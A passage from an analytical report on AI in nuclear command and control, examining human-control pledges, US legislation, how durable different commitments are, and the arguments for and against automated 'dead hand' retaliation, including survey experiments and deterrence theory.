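A promise of human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons covers one step in the chain. Adding the words "informing and executing" extends the promise to the steps before and after it. Informing the decision includes detecting a possible attack, analysing the data and preparing options. Executing it includes sending the order, checking that it is genuine and firing the missiles.

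Suppose an AI system ranks strike options for a president, who picks the first one. That meets the Biden–Xi wording, because a person made the decision. Under the joint paper, a person must also control the ranking if it counts as critical. Having an officer read the list before it goes to the president might meet that requirement. The joint paper's wider wording doesn't ban the software, but it gives a reviewer a reason to ask who checked its output.

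Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, satisfies a promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because an officer makes that decision, but it seems to break a promise that also covers execution, because the launch that follows is largely automatic. However, no modern missile has a person involved in every step of execution. Once a Minuteman crew has acted, the remaining steps are automatic. What the American, British and French promises require therefore depends heavily on the word "critical", which none of the three countries has publicly defined.

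The same problem arises with early warning. If software discards a radar track as a flock of birds, a human may never see it. If the track was a missile, discarding it was critical, but nobody could have known that in advance.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. Some may take "human control" to mean a person in the loop and others a person on the loop. In China, they write, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition covers everything from situational awareness to force management. Two governments could therefore sign the same commitment but exempt different systems from it. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major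 nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

None of the seven statements specifies when the human decision has to happen. A leader who switches on an automated launch system on Monday could argue that a launch on Thursday carried out a human decision. The American phrase "in the loop" leaves the least room for this argument, because the Pentagon's 2012 definition requires a person to select and authorise specific targets. "Human control" by itself leaves much more room. To rule out an autonomous nuclear weapon as defined in this report, a pledge would have to require a human decision after the warning arrives.

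### What Congress has done

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, including the Republican Ken Buck, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, with an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control". *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra 2024) describes the bill as requiring human oversight of everything that informs or executes a launch, but the funding ban was narrower and did not cover early warning or the drafting of options.

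The bill also had a practical weakness. It restricted the money spent on a launch but did not expressly forbid developing or buying the system. Funding bans work well when an official has to sign a contract and can refuse, but nobody will audit spending during a nuclear launch. A ban on building the system would take effect years earlier, when lawyers and budget staff could still stop the project. The bill lapsed without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

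Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the yearly act that sets US military policy, did become law. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The first half is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion with no legal force. In it, Congress welcomes AI for early warning, communications, planning and modelling the stockpile, and urges care.

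The second half is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three ways AI could do so: by affecting how weapons function, by affecting how forces check that an order is genuine, or by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

The section uses the verb "should", contains no prohibition, sets no condition on funding, requires no report and makes no official responsible for compliance. Its reference to human action is also narrow. It concerns the *execution* of a president's decision, so it mainly protects the role of the officers who pass on the order and turn the keys. An American version of Perimeter would be designed for a case where the president is dead and has made no decision, so a lawyer defending it could argue that the clause doesn't apply. An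 opponent could reply that a machine acting in place of the president compromises nuclear safeguards on any reading. I think the opponent has the stronger argument, but the text permits both.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, overstated its effect in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by saying that the section keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control". The section still has some value because it has no expiry date, and an official who proposed an automated launch system would have to explain how the plan fitted with it.

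The act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The two that the institute considers most notable create a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses, but neither limits nuclear launch.

The bill for fiscal 2027 could change much more, because the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would ban the use of AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls the ban categorical. The ban came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the main text. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on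 AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the measure "essentially bans" launching nuclear weapons with AI.

The word "detonation" is useful because it would arguably cover an uncrewed aircraft or underwater drone that a president had sent out but that decided for itself when to explode. But the draft does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The scope of "for any decision" is also uncertain. Read strictly, the phrase might even restrict software that advises the president, though the committee probably did not intend this, since the rest of the draft encourages the Pentagon to use more AI.

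The House committee's weaker version told the Pentagon to update its own directive on autonomous weapons and left most of the details to the department. On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate released versions of the bill that still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). A ban in a committee draft is not binding until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

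### How hard each commitment is to undo

The forms of commitment below run roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse. The times are estimates based on how the United States works.

| Form | Example | Who can reverse it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or summit statement | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The leader or a successor | The same day |
| Policy document | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The administration | Days, or months for a full new review |
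| Internal directive | National security memorandum, 2024 | The president or defence secretary, possibly in secret | Days |
| Funding ban | The 2023 bill, had it passed | Congress, or nobody if it simply expires | Within a year if Congress must renew it |
| Statute | The Senate's draft ban, if it becomes law | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Usually months, but days in an emergency |
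| Declaration binding in international law | France on atmospheric tests, 1974 | The state that made it, but not lawfully at will | At once in practice |
| Hardware | A launch circuit that needs people to close it | The state's own engineers | Months or years for a whole force |

A president controls the first three alone. A directive is firmer than a speech in that officers have to obey it. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework with a national security memorandum that forbade agencies from using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. But a president can replace one memorandum with another. In June 2026 Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. In August the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also planning to revise its guidance on using nuclear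 weapons to put more emphasis on tactical ones. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress.

Funding bans and statutes overlap, since Congress passes both, and the most important difference is whether the rule lasts. For years Congress renewed a requirement that the Air Force deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that Congress has now moved that rule into Title 10, the permanent code of military law, where it stands until a later act changes it. Congress could do the same with a ban on automated launch.

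Congress can repeal even a permanent statute. It banned research on low-yield nuclear warheads in 1993 and lifted the ban ten years later. It can also act quickly when frightened, as it did when it authorised the use of force within three days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A president who wanted an automated launch system during a crisis might get a repeal just as fast, though building and testing the system would take longer.

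Officials sometimes evade the law. In the 1980s Congress cut off military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but members of President Reagan's staff kept funding them with money from secret arms sales to Iran. A president might also claim that the power to command the armed forces overrides a law limiting how nuclear weapons are launched. Courts tend to avoid such disputes, so enforcement would depend largely on congressional committees with access to classified programmes.

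### When a declaration becomes law

A state can bind itself under international law without signing a treaty. The main authority for this is the International Court of Justice's two 1974 judgments in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the proceedings, but during 1974 its president and ministers said publicly that it would test only underground once that year's tests were over.

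The court ruled by nine votes to six that these statements had created a legal obligation, so there was no longer a dispute for it to decide. It reasoned that a public declaration binds a state if the state intends to be bound. The declaration needs no special form, and no other state has to accept it or offer anything in return. France could not reconsider whenever it liked, because other states were entitled to rely on its word.

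Critics, including some of the dissenting judges, doubted that France had meant to take on a legal duty. The court has since been more careful, and in 1986 it declined to treat a remark by Mali's president to a news agency as binding. In 2006 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out principles under which a declaration binds a state only if its terms are clear and specific. A state may not withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily, but a fundamental change of circumstances can justify withdrawal.

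By that standard, the present pledges on human control are probably not legally binding. Biden and Xi "affirmed the need" for human control and Russia described its current practice, but neither statement is worded as a promise. Britain's "we will ensure" is, but it appears in a strategy paper, with no sign that the government meant to create an obligation to other states. India's statement came from its foreign secretary, a civil servant, and under the commission's principles only heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers automatically have the authority to bind a state.

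A president could bind the United States with a one-sentence declaration that it accepts a legal obligation to all other states not to build or use an autonomous nuclear weapon. Breaking that obligation would be unlawful, but there might be no court to rule on the breach. France withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1974, the United States announced its own withdrawal in 1985, and neither Russia nor China accepts it. A breach would mostly damage the country's reputation.

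The wording would also need care. In 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case. The court refused, because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere. A declaration against AI "deciding to launch" could similarly fail to cover a simple timer, or a drone that chooses its target after launch.

### Locks and wires

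Hardware is the only form of commitment that could physically prevent a launch. If a circuit closes only when two people turn keys, a leader who wants to remove that requirement has to send engineers to every launcher. The Arms Control Association's submission to the UN recommends keeping AI software physically disconnected from launch authority. It also proposes "tripwires" in command systems that would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. Connecting the software later would take time and labour, whereas a tripwire written in software may be as easy to change as a directive, and fewer people would notice.

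Hardware safeguards also depend on the people who operate them. Blair, the former Minuteman officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command disliked the coded locks that civilian leaders had ordered for its missiles, and kept all the codes set to zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks made almost no difference for years.

The ranking would differ in other countries. A statute restrains an American president because Congress can refuse to repeal it. In China and Russia, the legislature rarely defies the leadership, so a law would bind Xi or Putin little more than a speech would. North Korea's parliament approved its law on nuclear forces without public dissent and would presumably reverse it if Kim asked. In these three countries, the physical design of the launch system would probably restrain leaders more than any law, but it is also the hardest restraint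 for a rival to inspect.

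## The case for automating nuclear retaliation

Very few scholars want any country to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The best-known exceptions are Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists. They argue that the United States may soon have too little time to retaliate if it keeps waiting for a president to give the order. Two older arguments support their case. Perimeter's builders said that guaranteed retaliation made Soviet leaders less likely to fire too early. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat becomes more convincing when the person making it can no longer back out.

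### Less time to decide

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) start their argument with how long an attack takes to arrive. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They quote a RAND engineer's estimate of six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies under power throughout at around five times the speed of sound.

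Other new weapons are hard to detect or track. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low along winding routes, and a Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container, so an attack could come from a cargo ship or a truck. Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on a ballistic missile and then steer through the atmosphere, so their target is unclear until the last few seconds.

The United States has to detect an attack, decide how to respond and order its forces to do so in the time available. Lowther and McGiffin fear that an enemy could act faster than this, perhaps by using a few cruise missiles to wreck the command system before the main strike. An enemy who thought this would work might try it. Deterrence depends on the enemy's belief that retaliation is certain, and retaliation is less certain if it requires one person to survive and think clearly for a few minutes.

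Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives to automation. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, for example by moving its land-based missiles around on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, leaving them as little time to respond as Washington has, in the hope of pushing them into arms control. Lowther and McGiffin see serious drawbacks in all three and offer automation as a fourth option. In 2019 they were tentative about it, writing that AI was "no panacea" and that their main concern was to get the problem taken seriously, whichever solution the country chose.

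By 2024 they were much more definite. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describe how the system could work:

1. After an election, in peacetime, the president goes through a set of possible attacks with advisers and chooses a response to each. Staff enter these choices into the system.
2. Several algorithms of different designs analyse the data at each stage of early warning. They must all agree before the system passes the data on. If they disagree, a person has to step in.
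3. In manual mode, the system shows the president the response closest to what he chose beforehand, and he makes the decision.
4. In a crisis, the president can switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary that he has done so. The system then detects incoming weapons, matches the attack to the closest of his chosen responses and authorises it.

The system would support human decisions in manual mode, but in automatic mode it would be an autonomous nuclear weapon, because nobody would make a decision after the warning arrived. Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, since the president would have already chosen the responses. But software would still determine whether an attack was under way and which scenario it most resembled, and those are the judgements that went wrong in the false alarms of the Cold War.

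The proposal's strongest argument concerns the weaknesses of presidents. According to Lowther and McGiffin, the president doesn't take part in the exercises that rehearse a nuclear attack. He would be making the decision for the first time, in less than ten minutes, while also trying to reach a bunker or an aircraft. He would probably choose better over a few calm afternoons with his advisers. If Blair is right that Cold War planners steered presidents towards early launch, the present system arguably gives the president little real choice anyway. However, the benefit of a calmer decision comes from thinking ahead, and manual mode would provide all of it.

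### A machine that lets leaders wait

Lowther and McGiffin want a system that reacts quickly on the president's behalf, whereas Perimeter's defenders claimed that it freed Soviet leaders from having to react quickly.

After the United States put accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first impact. A leader who expected to be dead by then had a strong reason to fire at once. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that it would retaliate against a real attack even if he was dead, but do nothing if the warning was false. Alexander Zheleznyakov, the former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Yarynich said the system was there "to avoid a tragic mistake".

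The logic is sound, since a nuclear explosion on your own territory is much easier to confirm than a missile launch on another continent. But there is little evidence that Perimeter restrained Soviet leaders. It came online in 1985, after the alarm that Petrov handled and the tensest years of the 1980s, and nobody has described an occasion when a Soviet leader held back because of it.

Soviet leaders had also become more cautious before Perimeter existed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with senior Soviet defence officials as the Cold War ended. According to the interviews, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin had forbidden officials to discuss launch on warning, and Brezhnev renounced pre-emptive strikes in 1980. During a 1972 exercise that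 required him to press a button, Brezhnev "trembled" and asked his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise.

The interviews partly support Perimeter's defenders. When political leaders demanded a real alternative to striking first, the military and its suppliers worked on stronger silos, better warning and command rockets of the kind Perimeter used. So Perimeter was probably part of a wider effort to make waiting possible, but nobody can say how much of the caution it caused.

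The calming effect also doesn't require removing the last human from the decision to launch. In Yarynich's version, leaders could relax because they knew someone in a deep bunker would survive to give the order. That is a good reason to build bunkers and radio links. General-Colonel Danilevich told the interviewers that the Soviet Union had explored fully automatic triggers but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But several of his colleagues said the military had deployed the triggers for use in a crisis.

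### Throwing away the steering wheel

Schelling was concerned with a different problem, which is that your opponent has good reason to think you are bluffing if carrying out your threat would destroy you. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment*, nobody imagined that he had stayed up the night before calculating whether it was the right policy. But the decision to declare war over Poland was a matter of policy, and a government can change its policy when the moment comes. Most nuclear threats made on behalf of an ally, or in support of an invasion, are more like the decision over Poland.

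His solution was for the person making the threat to give up the freedom to back down. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls this as the idea that "weakness is often strength" and that burning your bridges can be enough to defeat an opponent. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists irrevocable commitment as one of four ways to make a threat plausible. The others are to stake something you will lose if you back down, to make the victim unsure what would be rational, and to appear irrational yourself.

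The standard illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Suppose that the winner gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, a crash costs each driver 100, and nobody gains or loses if both swerve. If *p* is the chance that the other driver will keep going, a driver can expect:

- from swerving: −*p*
- from keeping going: (1 − *p*) − 100*p*

Swerving is better whenever *p* is above 1%, so even a small suspicion that the other driver won't turn is reason enough to swerve. But both drivers have the same strong reason to swerve, and both know it. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, *p* rises to almost 100% and the other has to give way, but if both do it, they crash.

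A leader who automates nuclear launch gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. A leader can also increase the risk of nuclear war by making public threats, putting missiles on high alert or giving launch authority to junior officers, but in each case a human still has to fire and may refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

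Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) takes this reasoning to its conclusion. After a rogue American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, the Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has built a doomsday machine. It will respond to any nuclear attack by covering the planet in radioactive fallout, and nobody can switch it off. Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, explains that the machine is convincing because it "rules out human meddling". But he points out that it is useless if nobody knows about it, and the Soviet government had not planned to announce it until Monday.

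### The Estonia experiments

No state is known to have openly threatened a rival with an automated launch system, so there is no record to show whether such a threat would work. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain and registered their predictions in advance.

Everyone read about an imagined crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Putin still leads Russia, and Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. He threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he has announced that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and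 American intelligence confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

People then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and how likely it was to use one by mistake even if NATO held back. They also said how strongly they would support British forces crossing the line.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
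|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | 117 members of parliament, October 2024 |
| What each person read | One version | One version, with milder wording | Both versions, in random order |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Yes; 20% strongly opposed crossing, against 10.9% | No significant effect | Yes, by about nine points |
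| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant effect |

As the theory predicts, automation in Study 1 made the threat more believable and nearly doubled the share of people who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line. But 42% to 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to backfire in the long run by making Russia seem more dangerous and increasing support for military spending and for Britain's own nuclear weapons. They found no such effect, perhaps because any nuclear threat from Putin, automated or not, pushed these attitudes about as far as they would go.

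### Why the results differ

The automated version in Study 1 said that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Because that sentence is blunt and a real system might have an override, Schwartz and Horowitz removed it for Study 2, along with the matching sentence about Putin in the other version. The effect on credibility remained. The effect on backing down pointed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant. The blunt sentence may have caused part of the original effect, or the true effect may be small and the two samples may have differed by chance.

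The answers from members of parliament are harder to explain. They thought Russia was equally likely to fire in both versions, yet they were less willing to cross the line when a machine was in charge. Because each of them read both versions, they could see what the experiment was comparing, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected. But then they should also have rated the automated threat as more credible. The sample is also small, and the nine-point difference amounts to only about ten people, though a difference that large would appear by chance only about one time in fifty if automation had no effect.

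Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The politicians' best guess may have been 39% in both versions, but they felt much less sure of it when the decision belonged to an unfamiliar machine that nobody could reason with. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Schelling's argument says automation should work by making the threat more credible. If uncertainty is the reason, its effect on these politicians was instead closer to Ellsberg's technique of making the victim unsure what would be rational. Either effect would serve a leader who only wanted NATO to stay out of Estonia.

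The accident results raise a deeper problem for the theory. In the game of chicken, a driver who swerves is safe. In Study 1, people thought that an automated system made nuclear use 12.3 points more likely if NATO crossed the line, but also over 13 points more likely if it didn't. On average, then, automation hardly changed how much safety NATO could gain by backing down, so someone who compared only those two risks would have had no new reason to do so. People nevertheless became more opposed to crossing the line. Fear of the machine may have made them more cautious in general, which Schwartz and Horowitz also consider possible. A strategy that relied on this reaction would be risky, because briefings from military advisers might dispel it.

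### What a survey cannot show

In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirm that the system is switched on. In a real crisis, nobody would know this for certain, and the doubt might reduce or even increase the effect. The people surveyed also made one choice, alone and with nothing at stake. A real government would spend days consulting its allies, moving its forces and talking to Moscow, and Moscow would respond.

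The experiments also provide very little evidence about Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, because they test whether automation helps an invader keep NATO out of a war. Lowther and McGiffin want to know whether it would deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Everyone already expects a country to retaliate for a nuclear attack if it can, so there is much less of a credibility problem for automation to solve. Deterrence then depends mainly on whether the country would still be able to retaliate.

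In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects they found "meaningful but modest" and oppose automation for NATO countries. They see their results mainly as a warning that a country like Russia might be tempted to automate.

### Submarines and stand-ins

The simplest reply to Lowther and McGiffin is that the United States can already retaliate after a surprise attack, because some of its missile submarines are always hidden at sea and don't have to fire within six minutes. O'Brien (2019) makes this reply in *Whither Skynet?* and also disputes that the new Russian weapons have changed much. A glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long flight, so it gives a president more time. Poseidon can attack coastal cities and ports, but not the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which is in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles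 could threaten Washington, but they have been able to for decades.

Missiles from Soviet submarines could also reach Washington in six minutes. The United States relied then on airborne command posts and on giving some officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and it could do both again. O'Brien suggests several other cheap measures, such as restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft so that it could stay in the air longer. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", a leader's sealed instructions for the captain to follow if the government no longer exists. British prime ministers already write these letters. Such a letter serves much the same purpose as a dead hand, but a person has to open it and act on it.

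Lowther and McGiffin object to relying on a second strike because it would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in the enemy's first strike. But automation wouldn't prevent those deaths. Retaliatory missiles cannot stop missiles already in flight, and at best might destroy weapons the enemy had kept back.

Lowther and McGiffin's system also needs a person to step in if its algorithms disagree. But the system is meant for situations in which there is no time for this or everyone with authority is dead. It would then have to either do nothing, so that retaliation was no longer assured, or retaliate without this safeguard. O'Brien also doubts that an automated system could cope with false or missing data. An enemy has a strong incentive to mislead American sensors before a war, and the sensors are vulnerable to attack once it begins. In response to Lowther and McGiffin's example of a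 program that mastered the board game Go, he points out that a Go player can always see where every piece is.

The reply about submarines depends on their ability to hide. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) says concealment has guaranteed the survival of nuclear forces until now, and notes that the US Navy has worried for decades about losing it. AI that could pick out a submarine's faint traces from satellite and undersea data would increase that risk. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 discussion, two former US officials disagreed about how soon this might happen. Chris McGuire said the United States couldn't count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi did not think the technology was close, but said that even a 10% increase in risk could change how the country deploys its forces.

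If submarines did become easy to find, the case for a dead hand would be stronger in one way, but the machine would also be more dangerous. A machine that waits for explosions is useful only if some missiles survive them. If few would survive, the machine would have to fire on warning, and the record of false alarms counts most heavily against machines that do that. Hiding the missiles better would remove the reason to fire early.

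### Secrets and bluffs

If the Soviet Union built Perimeter to deter the United States, keeping it secret undermined that purpose. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration knew about it. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of those years, had never heard of it. No one had told the Soviet Union's chief arms negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, either. The Soviet military kept the system secret partly because it feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it. Secrecy made more sense if the purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, since only they needed to know. But in that case Perimeter is not evidence that automated retaliation deters an enemy.

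Lowther and McGiffin suggest that Perimeter did affect American behaviour. They write that after the United States learned of the system, American nuclear doctrine was used to signal that Soviet leaders would not be directly targeted. They give no date, and Blair's article made Perimeter widely known only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. American intelligence may have understood the system earlier without telling Shultz, but Lowther and McGiffin offer no evidence of this.

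A public announcement can be a bluff, because any leader can claim to have such a machine. In 1959, 26 years before Perimeter, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned that if the West sent in tanks, "our rockets will fly automatically", according to a passage from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* reproduced on the website Athenarium.

Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a claim like this would be very hard to check. No state would show a rival its source code, because the rival might find a weakness in it. And the more useful automation is for making threats, the more reason leaders have to pretend to have it. Still, a rival might not need to be sure, since a 1% suspicion was enough in the game of chicken above. Schwartz and Horowitz expect the claim to be most believable from a leader who is losing a war, or who is known to distrust his own generals.

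### A threat that nobody can call off

A country could also use a machine that guarantees retaliation to protect an invasion. Lowther and McGiffin propose a dead hand that would respond to a nuclear attack on the United States, while the one in the Estonia scenario would respond to NATO aircraft defending an ally. The same hardware could serve either purpose with a different trigger, and a rival couldn't tell from outside which trigger the owner had set.

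Pakistan tried something similar without automation in 1999, when it sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir and hoped its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back, and scholars who doubt that nuclear threats work often cite this case. If automation made such threats even slightly more effective, more leaders might try them.

According to an essay in War on the Rocks, opponents of a hard line towards the Soviet Union objected to Schelling's argument from the start, saying that such commitments would reduce American flexibility and drive the Soviets into a corner. Automation strengthens this objection, because a threat persuades only if the other side believes it will be safe if it complies. Suppose NATO decides to stay out of Estonia, but a patrol aircraft strays over the border, or a Russian radar mistakes a flock of birds for one. Putin could overlook the mistake,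 but a machine would respond unless its designers had allowed for it.

A fixed trigger is also easy to work around. NATO could send infantry and artillery by rail, which would not set off a system that detects missiles and strike aircraft. Russia would then have to widen the trigger, which would make a mistaken launch more likely.

An off switch would make bargaining possible again, because without one Putin has nothing to offer in a negotiation. But if he can stop the machine, NATO is again left guessing whether he would really let a nuclear war happen, and automation has added little except a risk of malfunction. This is probably the most serious weakness in the argument for using a machine to tie a leader's hands, because better software would not fix it.

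Governments can also bind themselves in less dangerous ways. During the Cold War the United States stationed large numbers of troops in Europe, where a Soviet invasion would have killed tens of thousands of them and made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. *Credible Commitments* describes this defence as "nearly automatic". But people still made the decisions, and the United States could send more troops or bring some home as relations changed.

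### Which states have the best case

Lowther and McGiffin make the case for the United States, where it is weakest. The country has missile submarines at sea and several ways to pass on an order if the president dies. McGuire adds that it trusts its officers to carry out that order, and he sees substantial risk and minimal benefit in removing people from the decision. Britain and France also keep missile submarines at sea.

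Automation makes more sense for a state whose weapons are few or easy to find, whose leaders could die in the first minutes of a war, and whose ruler doesn't trust anyone else with launch authority. The Soviet Union met the last two conditions in the early 1980s, and Russia still meets them to some extent. McGuire thinks that Moscow automated because it doubted its people would carry out a launch order, and that an automated system might be preferable for Russia.

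Russia also had a reason to wait for explosions before retaliating, because its early-warning system was unreliable. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes how the Soviet breakup left several radars outside Russian territory, while most of the warning satellites were near or past the end of their working lives. A system that doesn't depend on early warning is more useful to a country in that position. The argument is weaker than it was in the 1990s, because Russia has since spent heavily on modernising its early warning and also has submarines and mobile missiles.

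North Korea now fits the description best. It has a small arsenal and no submarine force that could reliably hide part of it, Kim Jong Un holds all launch authority, and South Korea has openly planned to strike the leadership in a war. Kim could give officers standing orders to retaliate if he died, and his 2022 law may mean that he has. But he would have to trust those officers while he was alive, which an automated system would not require.

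A North Korean dead hand would also be among the most dangerous. The think tank RAND counts a false signal in Russia's Dead Hand as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear war could begin, even though Russia has decades of experience with warning sensors. North Korea has almost no such experience, and its sensors would have to distinguish an attack from an earthquake or an accident at one of its own bases.

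## The case for a state binding itself first

North Korea may have the most to gain from a dead hand, while the United States, Britain and France probably have the least, because their submarines can retaliate without one. Some analysts think a country in this position should renounce automated launch without waiting for Russia or China. Depp and Scharre, who come closest to making the whole argument, would prefer an agreement among the nuclear powers but want the United States to tighten its own rules even if Moscow and Beijing refuse.

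The argument has six steps. This version is a reconstruction from several writers, some of whom would not accept the conclusion.

1. Automated launch adds a risk of accidental nuclear war, which threatens its owner as well as everyone else.
2. A state with a secure second-strike capability gains little extra deterrence from it.
3. So such a state is safer without it, whatever its rivals do.
4. A policy of human control can lapse in a crisis or under a new government.
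5. Binding itself costs the state little now, because nobody knows of an existing programme that it would have to cancel.
6. A visible limit reassures rivals and helps to set a norm.

If all this is right, a state with a secure second-strike capability should bind itself now.

### Who holds which premise

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the accident risk. Even Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), who argue in *Out of the Loop* that automation can make a threat more credible, warn that adopting it could make nuclear use more likely. A state that owns autonomous nuclear weapons has as much to fear from an accident as anyone. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) quote the Cold War strategist Albert Wohlstetter in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, who wrote that the threat of mutual destruction gave both superpowers "every inducement" to make accidental war less likely.

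Horowitz and colleagues also argue that the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive risky automation will look. The corresponding claim is that a country secure in that ability gains little from such automation. Depp and Scharre rely on this claim when they say that the United States should answer new threats by strengthening its second-strike forces rather than "gambling humanity's future on an algorithm".

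An automated system might also give an enemy something new to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which officers, officials and academics played out a crisis. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. The games were about command systems in general, but automated launch would add more software for an enemy to disable.

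Several writers worry that current policy could lapse. Greene calls pledges like the American one "time and circumstance dependent", and thinks the United States keeps its pledge partly because it doesn't see other nuclear powers automating. He imagines Russia and China automating some of their missiles by 2050 and the Pentagon then abandoning its promise. The sponsors of the 2023 bill in Congress wanted to guard against "any future change in policy", according to a press release reprinted by the local news site Framingham Source. Kimball says that "changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate".

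The American pledge has so far survived a change of president, but it could still lapse. It could also erode without anyone deciding to drop it. Depp and Scharre warn of "creeping automation", and Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission.

The claim that a state gives up little by binding itself is based on Greene, who knew of no working system, and on Guerra, who wrote in 2024 that no country had announced plans to automate its nuclear systems fully. But Greene wants a joint ban led by the five recognised nuclear powers. Kimball calls for national laws as well as coordinated commitments or a treaty. Guerra is closer to Depp and Scharre, because she wants Congress to act first and hopes this will draw China into talks.

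### The payoffs for two states

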